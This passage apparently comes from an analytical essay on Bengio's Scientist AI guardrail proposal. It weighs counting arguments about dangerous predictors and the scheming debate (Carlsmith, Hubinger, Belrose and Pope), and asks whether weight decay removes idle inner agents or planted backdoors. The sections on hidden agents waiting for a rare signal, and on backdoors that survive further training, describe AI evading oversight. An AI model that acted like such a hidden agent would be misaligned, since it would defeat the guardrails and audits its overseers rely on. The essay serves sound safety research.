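An appendix gives a more detailed argument for sparsity. For one band, it bounds the share of dangerous predictors during training by

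exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

The term dΨ measures how sparse dangerous error patterns are in a d-dimensional space, with roughly one dimension for each possible question. N is the number of patterns that would bring about H, K₀ measures how much random initialization favors them, and K measures how much training adds to that. The share is tiny if dΨ is much larger than the other terms combined.

In the simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in this space. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for H, then on average 1 percent of the total squared error falls on them. By the paper's formula, the probability that at least 2 percent does is at most about 10^−850. But the answers a network with 70 billion parameters gives to trillions of questions can't all vary independently. The paper warns that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along directions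 in which networks vary a lot with little increase in loss. A single mechanism that changes thousands of related answers together could create such a direction.

Some mechanisms that approve harmful replies don't need a goal. If a predictor gives every question the same answer, its estimate of harm is the same whether a reply is released or withheld, so the guardrail in the chatbot example would approve every reply. The paper argues that starting networks near 50 percent on every question makes them less likely to be dangerous, because missing a hazard requires a low estimate of harm. But the paper's rule compares two estimates, so it would approve a reply if both were 50 percent. The argument would hold if the guardrail instead blocked every reply with a high estimated risk.

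Such a predictor is inaccurate, so training would push it out of its band. But R is the largest share in any band, including bands that training soon leaves, so a single band full of careless guards would make the main theorem uninformative. The appendix's version avoids this by weighting each band by how likely training is to be there. The careless guard also qualifies Bengio's claim to 80,000 Hours that the method protects against anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do. A random network used as a guard may let another system do things the network couldn't do itself.

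### How much training could add

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be modest because the training signal contains no information about which predictors would cause harm. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident, through a property that affects training, such as the size of their gradients. Suppose only one in a thousand predictors in a band had a certain kind of gradient, and all the dangerous ones were among them. If training kept only predictors with that kind of gradient, it would multiply the dangerous share by a thousand.

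Training could raise the share of dangerous predictors at a given level of loss without any signal about harm. Planning machinery might have this effect, because training builds it where it improves predictions, and a predictor may need it to coordinate harmful errors. If random networks in the same band of loss usually got there without planning machinery, dangerous predictors would be more common among trained networks than among random ones. The increase would matter little if the share started at 10^−301 but a great deal if it started at one in a million. The paper allows for such indirect effects but does not measure their size.

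In the interview, Bengio mentioned adding noise to gradient descent as one of the properties that help provide the guarantees. The paper makes the more cautious claim that noise might dilute an accidental concentration of dangerous predictors, and it leaves the effect of noise on C to further theory and experiments.

### Hidden optimizers and unspoken knowledge

The theorem counts predictors by their outputs, so it doesn't depend on finding an agent inside the network. Bengio and colleagues use this to answer the worry about inner optimizers. Harmful answers have to form a pattern that lets H happen, and the theorem counts every predictor with such a pattern, whether the answers come from an optimizer, ordinary approximation errors or a belief in some hidden strategic actor. This is an advantage over arguments that first have to define an agent. But an optimizer is also a likely way for thousands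 of errors to come from one mechanism, and the heuristic handles that case worst.

A network may also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge. The Scientist AI must state its reasons in ordinary language and assign a probability to each statement. If a plausible explanation doesn't support the conclusion, these probabilities contradict one another, and the objective penalizes that. The paper acknowledges that some knowledge may never be expressed in words, but argues that the guarantee doesn't require a full solution, because hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only through a pattern of wrong answers.

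Bengio described the resulting honesty as one-sided. The predictor might give an uncertain answer to a question it could have worked out, but users can trust it when it is confident that a statement is true or false. This holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The paper acknowledges that a finite predictor can be confidently wrong on rare questions, and an agent that waited for a rare signal would give its wrong answers on such questions.

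The posterior could also contain a malicious actor as an explanation of the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that auditors could find this by asking the predictor for its explanations, and that a model of a malicious actor would predict the harm the actor does, which would make the guardrail stricter. This reply works for an actor who operates in the world the model describes, but less well for the inhabitants in Christiano's argument about universal predictors, who choose what their hypothesis predicts and could make it predict no harm where harm would follow. The paper relies on a neutral prior to give such hypotheses little weight, but its theorem doesn't show that the prior does so.

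### How to test the claim

The paper proposes a way to refute a claim that R is small. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would count against the claim. They could also check whether gradients or other quantities available to training predict which networks with the same loss are dangerous. If so, C could be large.

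Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less, as the paper acknowledges. If researchers examined 1,000 trained predictors from one band and found none that were dangerous, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of trained predictors in that band were. They would also have measured the share after training, which combines the effects of R and C. Measuring R alone requires random networks with low loss, which are far too rare to find by drawing networks at random. The paper suggests using physicists' methods for estimating how common very rare states are.

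Outside critics have mostly questioned the project rather than the theorem. One essay on an earlier version of the plan argued that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an agent. This objection concerns what people do with the answers, which is outside the theorem's scope. The essay also argued that no one can learn causes from passive data, and that training on human text brings back the risk of malicious characters. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, but the essayist doubted that this would help much. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the old criticism that one can turn such an oracle into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agreed that this is possible and plans to build agents this way, with similar guarantees, but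 the 2026 paper doesn't cover them.

### The opposite count

Other researchers have counted differently and found that agents outnumber plain predictors. In Carlsmith's version, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to do well. Since there are more possible schemers, training should usually produce one. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this strict version. He gives more weight to a looser one, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously unless something in training rules it out. Hubinger also used the language of counting in a 2022 talk, saying that there are many ways to have an unrelated goal but only one way to have exactly the intended one.

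Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this reasoning in 2024 by applying it to overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data and fails on new data. A network that has memorized its training data can give any answers elsewhere, so there are far more ways to overfit than to generalize correctly. By the same reasoning, trained networks should nearly always fail on new data, but they don't. Belrose and Pope concluded that we shouldn't treat all possible outcomes of training as equally likely just because we lack better information. They made the same objection to the looser version of the argument.

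Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Suppose the data are 500 points on a line, and a network also has to predict 500 points it hasn't seen, each with a value of 10 bits. There are 2^5,000 functions that fit the known points, and only one of them is the line. But a program for the line might take just 100 bits, and any bits after it don't matter, so one in 2^100 random strings of bits begins with that program. Only one in 2^5,000 random tables of values matches the 500 known points. Programs for the line would therefore outnumber tables that fit the known points by a factor of 2^4,900.

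So counting programs predicts that networks generalize, and Hubinger saw no conflict with his argument about agents. One of his opponents objected that the count gives exponentially more weight to short programs, which is a substantive assumption rather than indifference. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. The opponent also doubted that reasoning about idealized computers carries over to neural networks. Another participant said Hubinger seemed to be making a simplicity argument that didn't involve counting. That seems right, because once short programs get more weight, the number of possible goals matters much less than how many bits it takes to specify an agent compared with a plain predictor.

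Belrose and Pope also rejected the assumption that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with one goal or another. They said that claims about an "inner actress" with alien motives are unfalsifiable. A commenter replied that such claims would be unfalsifiable only if no one ever developed tools that could read a network's motives from its internals. Another commenter was sympathetic to Belrose and Pope's point for the first very useful models, but noted that people seem to have internal goals, and sometimes scheme, although no one has found a goal slot in the brain.

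Their objection to the count of goals also applies to the count of errors. Of all the networks that fit a training set equally well, some share would answer 10,000 new questions correctly. If each answer were an independent guess with a 1 percent chance of being right, that share would again be 10^−20,000, yet trained networks routinely answer new questions correctly. Bengio and colleagues can reply that training favors mechanisms that produce correct answers, and that there is no reason to expect it to favor harmful ones. That is a reason to expect fewer dangerous predictors, but it depends on how training works, and counting 10,000 errors does not strengthen it.

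## Whether training removes machinery that does not help prediction

An idle agent makes no errors on the training text, so counting errors can't detect it. Whether it lasts depends on what gradient descent and weight decay do to parameters that have no effect on the loss.

### Gradients on idle parts

Take a single unit in a network. It computes an activation h from its inputs and adds v · h to the output, where v is its outgoing weight. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Then

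gradient on v = δ · h,

gradient on a weight inside the unit = δ · v · (slope of h with respect to that weight).

Many networks use units that output exactly zero whenever their total input is negative. If such a unit stays off on every training text, h and its slope are both zero, so both gradients are always zero and the loss can't change the unit. A unit with v = 0 also has no effect on the output, but if its h varies, v receives a gradient, and training will connect the unit if that lowers the loss. An agent that waits for a signal missing from the training text resembles the unit that stays off.

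It is hard for a transformer to block an agent's output completely, because many of its functions are smooth and never reach exactly zero. Suppose a gate like the one in the subagent example lets through 0.0045 percent of an agent's output on ordinary text. The gradient reaching the machinery behind the gate shrinks to the same fraction. If the leaked output makes predictions worse, training mainly closes the gate further and hardly changes the machinery.

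### How fast an unused weight shrinks

Weight decay doesn't need a gradient. In AdamW, long the usual training method for language models, each step changes a weight w by

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · u,

where η is the learning rate, λ is the decay coefficient and u is the update that comes from the loss. For an unused weight u is zero, so after t steps its size is (1 − ηλ)^t times what it was. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003 percent. After 100,000 steps,

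(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05,

so the weight has fallen to about 5 percent of its size. It halves about every 23,000 steps. A signal that passes through two such weights is multiplied by both, so it falls to about 0.25 percent. A long chain of unused weights therefore goes quiet much faster than any one of its weights shrinks.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) proves the same formula for part of a weight matrix. If the loss depends only on certain directions in the matrix, everything outside those directions shrinks by the factor (1 − ηλ)^t. The paper argues from this that some auxiliary components that help during training become redundant near the end and can safely be deleted. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes each weight as a moving average of past updates, in which old updates fade exponentially. With the settings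 above, an update loses about 63 percent of its influence in 33,000 steps, so a structure lasts only if training keeps renewing it.

How fast weight decay shrinks idle machinery depends on how the decay is implemented. Before 2017, programmers usually added a penalty on squared weights to the loss, which is equivalent to weight decay in plain gradient descent but not in Adam. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If an idle weight's only gradient came from the penalty, Adam would scale it up to a full step of about 0.0003, and a weight of 0.03 would nearly vanish within a few hundred steps. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) modified Adam by separating the decay from the rest of the update. The resulting method, AdamW, takes tens of thousands of steps to shrink an idle weight that much.

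### What weakens the shrinkage

The calculation assumed a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower the rate during training. Apte (2026) points out in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* that the decay at each step is multiplied by the current learning rate, so the total shrinkage depends on the whole schedule. Apte proposes multiplying the decay again by the ratio of the current rate to the peak rate, which weakens it further late in training. The table shows the effect of these rules on a run of 100,000 steps with a peak rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1. In the last two rows, the rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

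| Schedule | One weight, idle throughout | Path through two weights, idle throughout | Path through two weights, idle from halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Falling rate, standard decay | 19% | 3.7% | 45% |
| Falling rate, Apte's scaled decay | 30% | 8.9% | 77% |

Machinery that becomes idle late in training is therefore much more likely to last. An instrumental predictor might become idle late, since it depends on knowledge that a network may acquire only after a lot of training.

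Longer runs and higher learning rates shrink idle weights far more. Apte's largest network, with about 932 million parameters, trained for 374,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0048, which is 16 times the rate in the table. If the rate followed the same cosine curve, a weight that was idle throughout would shrink by a factor of about 10^43 under standard decay and 10^31 under scaled decay. The shrinkage depends on the decay coefficient times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Idle machinery survives in weakened form when this product is around 2, as in the middle row, but is gone when it is around 100.

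Random noise in the gradients also keeps weights from shrinking to zero. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analyzed a simplified case in which noise dominates the updates. Because AdamW rescales gradients, even very small noise produces steps of normal size. The weights settle where this jostling balances the decay, at a typical size of

√(η / 2λ) = √(0.0003 / 0.2) ≈ 0.039.

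The original value of each weight still fades at the rate calculated above, so an almost idle agent would end up with weights of ordinary size but random values. That would destroy the agent as surely as shrinking its weights would. A completely idle agent receives no noise, so its weights only decay.

Normalization can offset the shrinkage. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so shrinking all the inputs to a rescaling step by the same factor does not change its output. If two signals of 0.3 and 0.4 both fall to 5 percent of their size, dividing each by their combined length still gives 0.6 and 0.8. If only the first one falls, the result is 0.04 and 1.00. Normalization therefore offsets the shrinkage of an idle part if the network rescales that part separately, but not if it rescales the part together with signals that prediction keeps at full strength.

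Sharing weights with something useful gives machinery that does not help prediction the most protection from removal. In AdamW with weight decay λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.04 keeps its size if the loss pushes it away from zero with an average strength of λw = 0.004 times the typical size of its gradient. The useful function can therefore preserve the weight even if its steady push is 250 times weaker than the gradient noise.

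McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, observed this effect in language models by studying the few activations that grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In the open model Pythia-410m, the raw push that maintained these activations was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01, but after Adam's rescaling it exceeded the decay. Randomly chosen activations had almost no such push. Over training, the largest few persisted while many middle-sized ones eroded. In a smaller model, typical activations kept growing when the researchers switched off decay near their peak, but fell by 11 percent when decay continued at a constant learning rate. This is good evidence that decay removes weakly supported structure in real transformers, though McClendon and colleagues couldn't explain why some large activations survived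 and others didn't.

Adam's rescaling also lets a tiny increase in prediction loss count against an agent more than its size suggests, as long as the increase consistently affects the gradients of particular weights. Noise from ordinary text would probably outweigh this effect in weights that also serve prediction.

### Recipes without ordinary decay

Not every developer uses standard weight decay. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained standard language models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, none of them repeated, and found that they learned faster without decay. When the models instead trained on the same one billion tokens 96 times, removing decay severely worsened their loss on new text. Large pre-training runs resemble the first case more than the second, so a developer who cared only about prediction loss might leave decay out, and exactly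 idle weights would then never shrink.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models pre-trained with larger weight decay improved more from later fine-tuning. A developer who planned to train the model further might therefore use more weight decay and accept a slightly worse pre-training loss.

Other methods change which weights shrink. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies decay only where a weight's sign matches that of the optimizer's update. If the updates to an almost idle weight are pure noise, the signs match about half the time, so the weight shrinks about half as fast. An exactly idle weight has an update of zero, which has no sign, so whether it shrinks depends on how the program treats zero.

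*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) replaces weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. On models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, this rule matched the results of weight decay using 20 to 30 percent less training text. An idle part of a matrix would still shrink, because each update adds to the working part and the rule then scales the whole matrix down to its original size. If each update were 1 percent of the matrix's size and perpendicular to it, the idle part would lose about 0.005 percent per step, slightly more than in the AdamW example. But an entirely idle matrix would keep its full size indefinitely.

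### Shrinking weights is not freeing capacity

One argument is that training removes an inner agent because prediction could use its capacity. Weight decay instead penalizes the sum of the squared weights, regardless of how many there are or how much computation they use. A hundred weights of 0.01 therefore incur the same penalty as one weight of 0.1. Decay would shrink an unused weight even in a network with far more capacity than it needed.

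Training creates pressure to free capacity only through the loss. For the agent's parameters to be reused, some useful function must be able to improve by gradually taking them over, which can't happen to a unit that always stays off. If the agent takes up activation space that prediction needs, training can lower the loss directly by removing the agent.

Developers can also add such pressure on purpose. Zheng and Sharma (2026), in *Model Carving*, attach an adjustable gate to every sublayer of a transformer, where a sublayer is half of an ordinary layer. They add a price to the loss for every sublayer that remains, equal to the improvement that its computation would buy if they spent it on more training text:

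price = v · ln(1 + ρφ / (1 − φ)).

Here φ is the share of the computation that the sublayer uses, ρ is the share of the training text still to come, and v is how much lower the final loss would be if the amount of text grew by a factor of 2.72. For a run like Chinchilla's, the scaling law gives v ≈ 0.046. If a sublayer uses 1 percent of the computation, spending that computation on more text instead would lower the loss by about 0.00046 nats at the start of training and half that at the midpoint. The method is deliberately conservative and closes a gate, which removes the sublayer from the network, only if the sublayer lowers the loss by less than about a third of what the extra text would.

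Zheng and Sharma tested networks with 140 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The carved networks used up to 34 percent less computation per token, and ordinary networks needed up to 1.7 times as much training computation to reach the same loss. Part of the gain may come from the extra connections between layers that the carved networks also learn, but the results still suggest that ordinary training keeps whole sublayers that are not worth their computation. However, few or no sublayers disappeared when the gates started at 0.2 instead of 0.1.

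This method would remove an agent that was the only thing in a sublayer and did not help prediction. It would not remove an agent spread across useful sublayers, because the gates act only on whole sublayers.

### Circuits that fade

The best-known evidence for removal comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later switches to a general rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to weight decay. The paper studied one-layer transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Memorization and the rule both give correct answers on the training examples. The network learns the rule more slowly, but with enough examples, the rule needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Weight decay therefore strengthens the rule's circuit and weakens the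 memorizing one.

They tested this explanation in several ways.

- Networks that could only memorize, because their training labels were random, needed larger weights as the number of examples grew. Networks that used the rule did not.
- When a network that had learned the rule continued training on a small enough subset of the examples, it went back to memorizing, and its accuracy on other examples fell to nearly zero. The strength of the decay made no difference to the final accuracy.
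- Near the point where the two circuits should be equally efficient, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of both.

The second result shows that removal can be reversed. The current training data determine which circuit dominates, so a circuit that has weakened may strengthen again when the data change.

A toy model from Varma and colleagues also helps show when weight decay removes a circuit entirely. A circuit that supplies a share s of the output has weights of total size P · s^(1/κ), where κ is roughly the number of layers and P measures how inefficient the circuit is. Suppose one circuit has twice the P of another, and together they must supply a fixed output. With κ = 1, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the inefficient circuit still supplies 20 percent of the output. With κ = 3, it is smallest when the inefficient circuit supplies nothing. But the sum also has a local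 minimum where the inefficient circuit supplies everything, because a circuit that starts from nothing needs relatively large weights to supply even a small share. Decay shifts output toward the efficient circuit only once that circuit supplies more than about 1.5 percent. Decay alone may therefore never reach a better alternative, even when one exists.

The memorizing circuit was active throughout, competing with another circuit to produce the same answers, and the loss maintained both. It is therefore more like an agent that makes its own predictions alongside a plain predictor than an agent that passes on a predictor's estimate. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the size of weights, not limited space in the activations or interference between circuits. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, so something besides weight decay must also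 favor the general rule.

Useful machinery can fade during training even without weight decay. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled examples, some of the same kind of character as the one to be labeled, which came last. The network could copy the label from a matching example, which is in-context learning, or remember it from training. To tell these apart, they tested the network with labels assigned at random for each input. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared over as many as 50 million training steps, while the training loss kept falling. Training in an earlier study had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

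Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, although extra width didn't consistently help networks that could only learn in context. Singh and colleagues therefore suspected that in-context learning and memorizing labels compete for space in the activations. If so, pressure to free capacity acted on machinery that was good enough to solve the task. Moderate weight decay preserved in-context learning, presumably because in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorizing labels does. Weight decay can therefore counteract the competition for capacity, and it could protect an inner agent that needed only small weights.

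A new strategy can reuse parts of the one it replaces. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that showed this in a two-layer transformer trained on a simpler version of the task. The strategy that took over was a hybrid, which recalls from training which label belongs to a character but needs that label to appear somewhere in the input. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, all but the very earliest behaved almost as before, so the second layer had hardly changed when the strategy did. The first layer had switched from looking at the previous token to looking at the current one, and the new strategy reused the rest.

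The two strategies also helped each other. In-context learning developed slowly when it was the only strategy the data allowed, but quickly when the network started with a second layer taken from the end of normal training. When the matching example was the same image as the character to be identified, in-context learning was no longer at a disadvantage, and it persisted. If an agent inside a language model faded in a similar way, most of its machinery might remain because it helps prediction, and later training could put that machinery to a new use.

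More recent experiments with small networks find the same general tendency. According to *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), two-layer networks that start with large weights first fit the data and then, under continued decay, gather their units into a few groups that respond to similar inputs. They still end up with more groups than the target function needs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) varied the decay coefficient from 0 to 10 and found that higher decay made networks easier to approximate with pruned versions, from which researchers have deleted parts. Decay thus concentrates what a network does in fewer parts, but neither result shows that it removes everything unnecessary.

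### Layers that can be cut

Large language models seem to contain a lot that they could do without. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of neighboring layers from open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the blocks whose output was most similar to their input, joined the remaining layers, and repaired the damage with brief training on at most 328 million tokens. The 80-layer Llama-2-70B kept most of its score on a broad multiple-choice test until nearly half of its layers were gone. The limit was about 35 percent for Mistral-7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and 20 percent for the Qwen models.

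After the repair, the prediction loss rose slowly and steadily with the number of layers removed, so the layers had been contributing something. The loss therefore doesn't support the view that training leaves a great deal of idle machinery in place. Scores on grade-school mathematics and on a test of common sense fell as soon as any layers were missing. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) used a more thorough repair, training the cut models on mathematics answers that the original model had written, but they still performed well below the original.

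The scaling law also implies a slow rise in loss, since a 35-billion-parameter model trained from scratch would have a loss only about 0.02 nats higher than a 70-billion-parameter one. The layers therefore do help prediction, but only a little. The result is still relevant to agents because it shows how much machinery training keeps for a small improvement. An agent whose parts helped prediction as little as these layers do could be just as likely to survive training.

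Results from small networks are similar. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took a transformer that had learned modular arithmetic and deleted units one at a time from a layer of 4,096, always choosing the one whose removal raised the training loss least. Fewer than 300 units were enough for high accuracy on new examples. But the smaller circuit matched the full network's trigonometric method much less closely, with a measure of fit falling from 0.99 to 0.44. So being able to delete a unit doesn't show that the unit was doing nothing.

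### Behaviors that researchers planted

Researchers have also trained language models to behave normally unless a particular signal appears, then tried to remove the hidden behavior with further training. In several of these studies, the behavior survived. This shows that a network can carry machinery that ordinary inputs don't reveal, and that more training doesn't reliably remove it.

The shrinkage calculation helps explain why. If the later training never contains the signal, the parts that respond only to the signal receive almost no gradient. Such training is also short and usually has a low learning rate. With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by 0.1 percent, and the effect of a path through two such weights shrinks by 0.2 percent. The behavior should survive almost unchanged. The same machinery could still disappear over a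 full pre-training run, where the total decay can be thousands of times greater.

These studies also don't test how an agent could form without being planted, which is the hardest step. The researchers rewarded the hidden behavior on examples that contained the signal until the network learned it. Training to predict ordinary text provides no such examples. An unplanted agent would have to form by chance, or from machinery that was useful for something else, before training could preserve or remove it.

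### Subnetworks present from the start

In the 2021 forum post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested that the machinery might not have to form. His argument builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains small subnetworks, or "tickets", that happen to suit the task, and that training succeeds by finding and strengthening them.

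1. Call the actual training process T. A sufficiently clever person could design another process, T′, that produces the same behavior on all of T's examples and harmful behavior on some others.
2. If training works by finding tickets, the ticket that makes T′ succeed must already be in the random network.
3. That ticket does well on T's examples, so T has no reason to reject it and might well find it.

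Demski first devised this as an argument against one form of the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was. Demski also points out that the existence of T′ alone doesn't seem to be enough reason to expect T to behave harmfully. Demski concluded, more modestly, that some safety proposals have a gap. If a method only keeps an honest network honest, its proponents have to show that the network starts out honest.

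A commenter raised two objections. First, harmless tickets might outnumber the harmful one and so determine the network's behavior, even if the harmful one scores just as well. Second, the ticket might become harmful only because T′ trains it to be. The commenter compared such a ticket to a person who is not a murderer today but could be brainwashed into committing murder on hearing a codeword. Demski agreed that this second possibility fits the original hypothesis and would remove the worry. It fits less well with a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which training hardly changes the network and mostly selects among functions already there.

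A rough count shows why the mere existence of a subnetwork means little. A random network with 70 billion weights contains about 2^17,500,000 different sets of one million weights. If we ignore how the weights have to connect, that is enough for some set to match almost any million-weight circuit to about 17 bits of precision per weight. By the same count, the network also contains subnetworks that play chess or store a French dictionary. All the information about the circuit lies in the choice of which weights to keep, and something in training has to make that choice.

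Weight decay also works against tickets that are present from the start. A subnetwork that stays inactive throughout training decays for the whole run, so it shrinks more than machinery that becomes inactive later. Sharing weights with useful functions could prevent this, but the subnetwork would then probably degrade, as Cohen and Hutter expect of a subagent that shares parameters with the predictive machinery. Demski's suggestion is therefore most plausible for training without weight decay, or for a subnetwork that helps prediction from early on.

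### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments follows an idle agent through pre-training. The small circuits all took part in producing the answers, the layers helped prediction, and the planted behaviors faced only short later training. A direct test could begin by planting a harmless mechanism early in pre-training, such as one that writes a fixed word after a signal that never occurs in the training text. Researchers would then continue with the usual data and optimizer and record, at regular intervals,

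- how strongly the mechanism responds when they supply the signal,
- how large its weights are, compared with the prediction (1 − ηλ)^t,
- how much gradient it receives from ordinary text,
- how much the training loss changes when they delete it.

Repeating the run without weight decay would separate the effect of decay from that of competition for capacity. Repeating it in networks of different widths would show whether the mechanism disappears faster when capacity is scarce. Further runs could vary the number of weights the mechanism shares with prediction, since that number probably matters most.

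Measuring very small effects on the loss would take a lot of text. The earlier estimate for an agent that takes up one concept's worth of capacity was 0.000000028 nats per token. If deleting a mechanism changed the average loss by that much, and the change varied from token to token by about 0.001 nats, researchers would need about 1.3 billion tokens just to make the statistical error as small as the effect. They could measure the mechanism's response to the signal with far less text.

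Even a clear result would give only the rate at which training removes such machinery. The amount in a finished network also depends on how often new machinery appears. If one idle mechanism arose every 10,000 steps and each lasted 33,000 steps on average, a network would contain about three at any time, even though training eventually removed each one. To measure how often they arise, researchers would have to search ordinary networks at many points during training for mechanisms that nobody planted, without knowing in advance which signal would activate them.
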